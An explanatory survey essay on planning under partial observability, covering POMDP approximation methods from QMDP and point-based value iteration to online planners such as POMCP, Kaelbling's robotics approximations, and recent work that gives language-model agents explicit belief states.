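The Brown group was already working on approximations in 1995. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a method called QMDP. It first solves the MDP that the agent would face if it could see the state. The result is a number Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full knowledge. While acting, the agent averages these numbers over its belief state and takes the action with the highest

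Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

In the tiger problem with γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. Opening the correct door is therefore worth 10 + 90 = 100, opening the wrong one −100 + 90 = −10, and listening −1 + 90 = 89. At even odds, opening a door is worth 45 on average, so the QMDP agent listens. But it listens only because that avoids both doors at the smallest penalty. If it could also wait for a reward of 0, it would wait forever, because waiting would be worth 90.

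The calculation assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step, so QMDP gives an action no credit for the information it provides. It can also act too soon. If hearing is 65% reliable, a QMDP agent opens a door once one side leads by four sounds, while the optimal plan waits for a lead of five. The same assumption makes its value estimates too optimistic, and *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) describes them as an upper bound on the true values. QMDP's policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal, but computing it takes little more work than solving an MDP. The method is still in use, and *Vec-QMDP* (2026) adapts it for real-time driving.

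In the 1995 paper, Littman and colleagues tested several simple methods on very small problems and found them all close to optimal. None could solve a slightly larger and noisier robot-navigation problem, but a combination of two new approaches did well on it. In the 1998 article, the group reports a "very good" solution to a hallway problem with 89 states and 16 observations. They approximated the value function, using simulation to make it most accurate for belief states that the robot often visits. This took them well past the 15-state limit, but without the error bound that exact value iteration provides.

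Another approach limits the size of the plan. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, a paper that Kaelbling and Cassandra co-wrote, looked for the best plan graph with a fixed number of nodes. Checking one graph is easy, since its value follows from a set of linear equations, one for each pair of a node and a state. For a five-node graph in the tiger problem, that means ten equations. The difficulty is the number of graphs. Each node needs one of three actions and a successor for each of two observations, which allows

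3⁵ × 5¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 billion

five-node graphs, although many differ only in how the nodes are numbered. The paper shows that this search is intractable too, but that restrictions on the problem or the graph can make it much easier. A complete search finds the best plan of the chosen size, with no guarantee that a larger one wouldn't be better.

### Planning for selected belief states

Point-based methods keep the value vectors but drop the search for witness points. The planner works with a finite set of belief states. At each one, it constructs the best new vector for every action, as the witness algorithm does at a witness point, and keeps the best of these. It doesn't check whether more vectors would be useful at other belief states, so a pass over 1,000 belief states adds at most 1,000 vectors.

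Point-based value iteration (PBVI), from 2003, never overestimates the optimal value if it starts from a lower bound. It gives up optimality at the belief states it leaves out. SARSOP, from 2008, concentrates on belief states the agent could reach by acting optimally. Nobody knows these in advance, so SARSOP estimates them and revises the estimate as it plans. It also maintains an upper bound on the value alongside the lower one. As *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the value is optimal when the two bounds meet, and until then the gap shows how much value the policy could be losing.

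These methods moved the limit from dozens of states to many thousands. A common test is RockSample, in which a robot on a grid uses a noisy sensor to tell which rocks are worth collecting. Each rock can be good or bad, so every additional rock doubles the number of states. In *Neural Value Iteration* (2025), You, Çakır and colleagues ran SARSOP on versions with 12,544 and 247,808 states, and it had the highest average scores in their comparison. But just loading the larger version took more than 24 hours and about 14 gigabytes of memory.

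A 20-by-20 grid with 20 rocks has 419 million states, and every value vector needs an entry for each. You et al. replace each vector with a small neural network that estimates the entry for any state. They train it on a sample of states and use simulation in place of exact sums. With planning limited to 24 hours, their method scored 12.3 on this problem, and the next best method in the comparison scored 4.6. Errors from the networks and simulations enter the value estimates, so the method loses the certainty of an exact backup, the calculation that produces each new vector. SARSOP had higher average scores on the smaller versions, where it could run.

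### Planning one action at a time

All the methods so far prepare a policy in advance. An online planner instead plans before each action, and only for the agent's current belief state. The best-known example is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It represents the belief state as a collection of sampled states, called particles, and needs a simulator of the problem instead of full probability tables.

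*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes the procedure. POMCP draws one particle and treats it as the true state for one simulated run. At each point in the tree of possible futures, it chooses the action with the highest

V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha))

Here h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average return after taking action a, and N counts visits. The second term favours rarely tried actions. After 100 visits, an action tried four times gets a bonus of 1.07c and one tried 81 times gets 0.24c. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, POMCP adds a new node, estimates the remaining reward with a quick simulation and updates the averages along the path. When planning time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and starts again from the matching branch.

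Silver and Veness used POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP can handle a problem this large because it never lists the states, but it gives no guarantee about the action it picks after a limited number of simulations. Its estimates approach the optimum only as the number of simulations grows without limit, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many simulations.

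Newer planners run many simulations at once. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) introduces VOPP, a planner designed for graphics processors that runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel. In one test, with 169 × 2¹²⁴ states (about 4 × 10³⁹), a robot must cross a partly unknown map. VOPP reached the goal in 94% of trials, compared with 77% for the best earlier parallel planner and 21% for POMCP. In a two-robot version of RockSample, VOPP earned more reward with 0.01 seconds of planning per step than POMCP did with 10 seconds. Part of that gap comes from hardware, because POMCP ran on an ordinary processor.

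Planning far ahead is a separate difficulty because the tree of possible futures grows exponentially with depth. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Think Fast and Far* that existing online planners tend to perform poorly beyond about 15 steps. Their planner, ROP-RAS3, uses a fast motion planner to propose whole sequences of actions and has solved problems that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. In the hardest simulation, a robot arm must remove obstacles from a shelf, fetch a can from the back and place it on the top shelf. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70% of 30 runs, while a version of POMCP that used the same kind of action sequences succeeded in 10%.

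ROP-RAS3 is fast, but it solves an altered problem that subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from a given reference policy, so even a perfect solution may not be optimal for the original POMDP. The result also depends on how the designer chooses the sequences. When the planner sampled its targets without considering the robot's uncertainty, success on the shelf task fell to 23%.

Particles work less well when the state has many parts, because few of the samples fit what the agent observes. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) therefore sample only the parts of the state whose distribution has no convenient formula and calculate the distribution of the rest directly. In a simulated search for victims in a building, they use particles for the robot's route and formulas for the positions of landmarks and the probability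 of a victim in each room. With ten particles, this method estimated positions more accurately than ordinary sampling did with 10,000. Its planner needed 100 simulations to match the reward that a planner based purely on sampling obtained with 1,500.

The approach depends on formulas that are quick to evaluate. If the robot's map is a grid of cells that may be empty or occupied, a laser reading depends on all the cells along the beam. Calculating the expected reading exactly requires considering every combination of empty and occupied cells along the beam, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional cell.

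## What did the paper change, and how is the model used now?

Other methods soon overtook the witness algorithm, but the 1998 article's definition of the model is still used. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites the article for the belief update but doesn't use its algorithm. The MIT course lecture *Discrete partially observable domains* (2026) still lists the POMDP and the belief MDP among the things students should know.

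The notation has changed more. Most papers keep S, A, T and R, but *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses Z for the observation function, which was O in the 1998 article. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) uses Z for the set of observations.

The tiger problem became a shared test case. Chattopadhayay and Halder use it to test language-model agents, keeping the original rewards and the 85% chance that listening gives the tiger's correct location. It works well as a test because anyone can work out what a good agent should do, but with only two states it doesn't test how agents handle larger problems. Citation counts don't show how later papers used the work, since a paper that borrows the model's definition in one line counts as much as one that builds on the algorithm.

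### Using a model without solving it

Kaelbling kept the model and gave up on optimal solutions. In 1996 she, Cassandra and James Kurien used it for robot navigation in an office building. Their robot tracked its full belief state but chose its actions with quick heuristics, such as acting as if it were in the most probable place.

She defended this approach in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released on 12 March 2019. She found it odd that some researchers avoid POMDPs because they are intractable: "the problem you have to solve is the problem you have to solve". In her view, the world is not really a POMDP or any other such model, but treating it as one makes clear what the ideal answer would be. Engineers can then approximate step by step until the calculation is feasible. She described her interest as doing "a very bad job of very big problems", but she also wished for a formal way to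 say what such a job guarantees.

Kaelbling also argues, in an undated seminar abstract titled *The Last Four Frames Is Not All You Need*, that at least some subclass of POMDPs must be efficiently solvable, because people and other animals behave effectively although they see little of the world at once. Woods (2025), in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, quotes her on regularities that might help, such as that gravity points down and matter tends to clump together. Her argument is better evidence that good-enough behaviour can be computed efficiently than that near-optimal behaviour can, because nobody knows how far an animal falls short of the best policy. It also leaves the subclass undefined. The condition that Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi found is one candidate, but it concerns observation probabilities rather than physical regularities.

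### Assuming the likeliest observation

In 2010, Kaelbling, Robert Platt, Russ Tedrake and Tomás Lozano-Pérez proposed one of her main approximations, which is to plan as if each observation will be the most likely one. With 15 possible observations per step, a complete ten-step plan has about 5.8 × 10¹¹ branches, but under this assumption it has only one. The robot follows that branch and makes a new plan if it observes something else.

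The assumption causes trouble when the robot is searching for an object. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of six drawers. The first drawer is most likely empty, and so are the next few, so the planner produces a plan to open nearly all of them. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that if the object could be anywhere in a continuous space, the planner never predicts finding it at any particular spot.

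They instead assume that the object is in the most probable place and that the robot will see it there. This gives shorter plans but may require more of them. They also prove that if every new plan checks places that held at least a fraction δ of the initial probability, the robot needs at most about 1/δ + 1 plans before it knows where the object is. Their planner has δ = 1/6, so the limit is seven. The proof applies only when objects stay put and sensors make no mistakes.

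In 2013 Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez extended task and motion planning to belief states. Task and motion planners choose a sequence of skills, such as grasping and placing, together with the grasps, positions and paths that make each skill physically possible. With the extension, the goal is a condition on the robot's belief state, such as high confidence that the lights are off, so a plan can include looking to check.

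Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, still call optimal planning for such robots "completely computationally intractable". They combine several shortcuts, including treating some subproblems as independent and considering only likely outcomes and observations. They also plan at several levels of detail. A robot that has to clean the house and then cook dinner plans the cleaning in detail and leaves the cooking as a single abstract step. If it later finds too few eggs for a soufflé, it drops the soufflé but keeps the goal of making dinner.

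Replanning can correct a wrong guess about a drawer, but it can't undo opening the tiger's door. After one sound, a planner that assumes the most likely state is the true one would open a door with only 85% certainty, for an expected reward of −6.5. A belief-space goal can prevent this by requiring, say, 95% certainty before the agent opens a door. But the designer has to choose that threshold, whereas in an optimal policy it follows from the rewards.

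### Letting a vision model fill in the belief

In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), Zhao, McClinton, Kaelbling and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to maintain the belief state. Their system, BKLVA, stores facts such as "this cup is empty" as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. After each action, it uses the model to determine which facts the new camera images show to be true or false.

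An ordinary planner then needs a way to plan actions that gather information. BKLVA splits each such action into two versions, one that finds the cup empty and one that finds it full, and lets the planner pick whichever suits the goal. The robot carries out the action and replans if it observes the other outcome. The planner is again assuming a convenient observation, but here that observation doesn't have to be likely.

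Zhao and colleagues tested the system in a simulated environment built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. In the first task, nothing is hidden from the robot. In the second, it must open a drawer to find out what to remove, and in the third it must weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones. The other methods in the table also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and received the same descriptions of the available actions.

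| Method | Move cups | Clear a drawer | Sort boxes by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model plans directly | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| It describes the scene, a language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| It labels the facts, a language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The third row is the most informative comparison, because that method also extracts facts from the images but has no category for "unknown" and no symbolic planner. Because it lacks both, the comparison can't show how much each contributes. BKLVA's successful drawer runs had an average path efficiency of only about 0.4, where 1 is the shortest possible path. The team demonstrated the system on a real robot but did not measure a success rate. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the zeros may not hold for them.

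BKLVA, like the 1992 planner CNLP, does not represent degrees of uncertainty, so the robot cannot act on a good guess about a cup. The system also assumes that observations are correct and that known facts stay known until the robot changes them. Zhao and colleagues accept these limits to keep planning fast.

### When the hidden state is a person's goal

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used the POMDP for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The model reduces to a POMDP in which the person's goal is part of the hidden state and the person's actions are the robot's observations. A coordinator chooses the robot's action and a rule for what the person would do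 under each possible goal. The best joint behaviour then depends only on the visible state and the robot's belief about the goal. If a robot thinks the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and it gains 10 for bringing the right one and loses 10 for the wrong one, fetching either is worth 0 on average. Asking first, with a penalty of 1, is worth 9. The reduction assumes that the person follows the coordinator's rule, and a robot that misjudges how people act on their goals will draw the wrong conclusions from what it sees. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Christoffersen and colleagues, where in one version of the test the agent must find a written command before it knows which goal to pursue. That test is not a cooperative game of this kind.

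### Do language-model agents need a belief state?

A language-model agent usually works from a growing transcript of its actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that two transcripts can justify the same belief state and still lead the model to different actions. Their Belief-State Engine is a separate program that performs the Bayesian update and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. They prove that the combination is a policy on the belief MDP, though the model can still choose badly.

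They planned to compare it with six other methods, remove or change ten parts of the design, and repeat the main test on an open-weight model. Because of the cost of the model calls, they ran only two comparison methods, tested three of the ten changes, and did not repeat the main test. The abstract presents all the planned work as done. All the agents used GPT-4o. In their version of the tiger problem, the agent starts with one free sound and the episode ends when it opens a door.

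| | Sees only the latest sound | Keeps a written summary | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Further listens, on average | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average discounted reward | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| 95% interval | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −4.41 to 8.24 |

The agent with the Belief-State Engine often listened again and the other two agents never did, which is a clear difference in behaviour. The difference in reward is less certain. According to the paper's text, the engine's interval excludes zero, but the interval in its table includes zero. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration for 25 episodes, the agent found the correct door 84% of the time instead of 95%, with an average reward of −9.23.

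The language model also contributes little here. A one-line program that opens a door once the belief passes 0.9 would earn about 4.5 on average in this version of the problem. Planned comparisons with QMDP and POMCP, among others, were not run.

Their second test, a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, gave no clear winner. The agent with the written summary had the highest average reward, 7.87, against −2.80 for the Belief-State Engine, but the intervals overlap heavily. One possible reason is that the model, as the paper describes it, was instructed to maximize its immediate reward. A scan lowers the reward by 0.5 and waiting lowers it by 0.1, so an agent that followed this instruction exactly would give information no value and never scan, even if its beliefs were correct.

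The main objection to explicit belief states is that a learned policy can do without them. The belief state is calculated from the history, so a policy that reads the whole history has at least as much information as one that uses only the belief state. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept this in principle but argue that language models use the history poorly in practice. Their experiment can't settle this, because they also didn't test an agent that reads the full transcript.

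Christoffersen and colleagues come closer to a test. In their game, Scavenger, an agent searches a floorplan of three to six rooms for a hint that indicates one of three markers. It must then go to that marker and guess. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses before it has seen the hint, or picks the wrong marker. A belief-space planner first solves many games in a simulator. A neural network then learns to imitate the planner, using only camera images and its memory of the game so far.

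Simple imitation works badly because the planner continues its current task during most time steps, so the network learns to continue too. The training therefore gives extra weight to the moments when the planner switches tasks. It also reuses the network's own successful runs if they are at most 10% longer than the planner's. The resulting policy succeeded in more than 90% of games. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards alone, never succeeded in more than 5%, even with at least 50% more simulator steps. One of them found the hint nearly every time but did not learn to use it.

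The finished agent supports the objection, since it holds back its guess without calculating a belief state. But it learned to do so from a planner that had one. The failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because each method was trained only once and both reinforcement learners used the same basic algorithm.

The imitating policy also did worse on larger floorplans, succeeding in 80% of games with eight rooms, 50% with twelve and 36% with eighteen. Planning at run time might work better, but the paper does not report the planner's success rate on these floorplans.

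On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kaelbling noted that a model and a planner together are also a policy. This kind of policy takes up less space than one that stores its answers, but it needs more time to choose an action. In *The role of rationality in modern robotics* (Sciascia, 2026), an interview published on 11 August, she proposed turning the results of reasoning into fast policies for common situations and keeping the reasoning for unusual ones. She still called "explicit representation of the uncertainty" the key to robust behaviour, because it lets a robot act cautiously or decide to find out more. A belief state that people can read also lets them check why the robot acted, though she would not call this the key to safety.

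### Where does the model come from?

The other objection is that a correct model is rarely available. Chattopadhayay and Halder concede that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong, and note that ordinary POMDP planners have the same problem. The problem is worse with cameras, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible image in every state.

Schäfers and colleagues replace that part of the model with an image classifier. In their example, a car approaching a junction has to judge the colour of a traffic light. The belief update needs the probability of the image given the colour, while a classifier estimates the probability of the colour given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

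Pr(image | colour) ∝ Pr(colour | image) / Pr(colour)

Here Pr(colour) is how common the colour was in the training images. Suppose red and green were equally common there, the car's current belief in green is 0.2 and the classifier gives green 0.9. The new belief is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The car doesn't have to calculate the probability of the image itself. If the classifier is exact, the result equals the standard belief update. Since real classifiers make mistakes, Schäfers and colleagues also estimate how reliable each prediction is, and either ignore doubtful predictions or give them less weight. This made the method more robust to corrupted images, and the method outperformed end-to-end reinforcement learning on their test problems. Those problems have few states and actions, though, and someone still has to supply the transition probabilities.

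Language models may be able to draft the missing parts. In 2025, Aidan Curtis, Kaelbling and colleagues had one write the components of a POMDP as short probabilistic programs, which they then tested against recorded experience and revised. This testing matters because a language model can turn a probability into a certainty. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues gave models a navigation test with statements such as "one room lies west of another 83% of the time". When the models wrote a formal description of the building for a planner, they treated these statements almost as facts. If a plan relies on five independent statements like this one, all five are true only 39% of the time.

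The set-up encouraged this mistake, because Huang and colleagues told the models to fill in every missing fact and used a planning language that cannot express probabilities. They point to two systems that avoid this restriction. Tru-POMDP generates several hypotheses about unseen objects before it searches over belief states, and PO-PDDL learns a symbolic POMDP from demonstrations.
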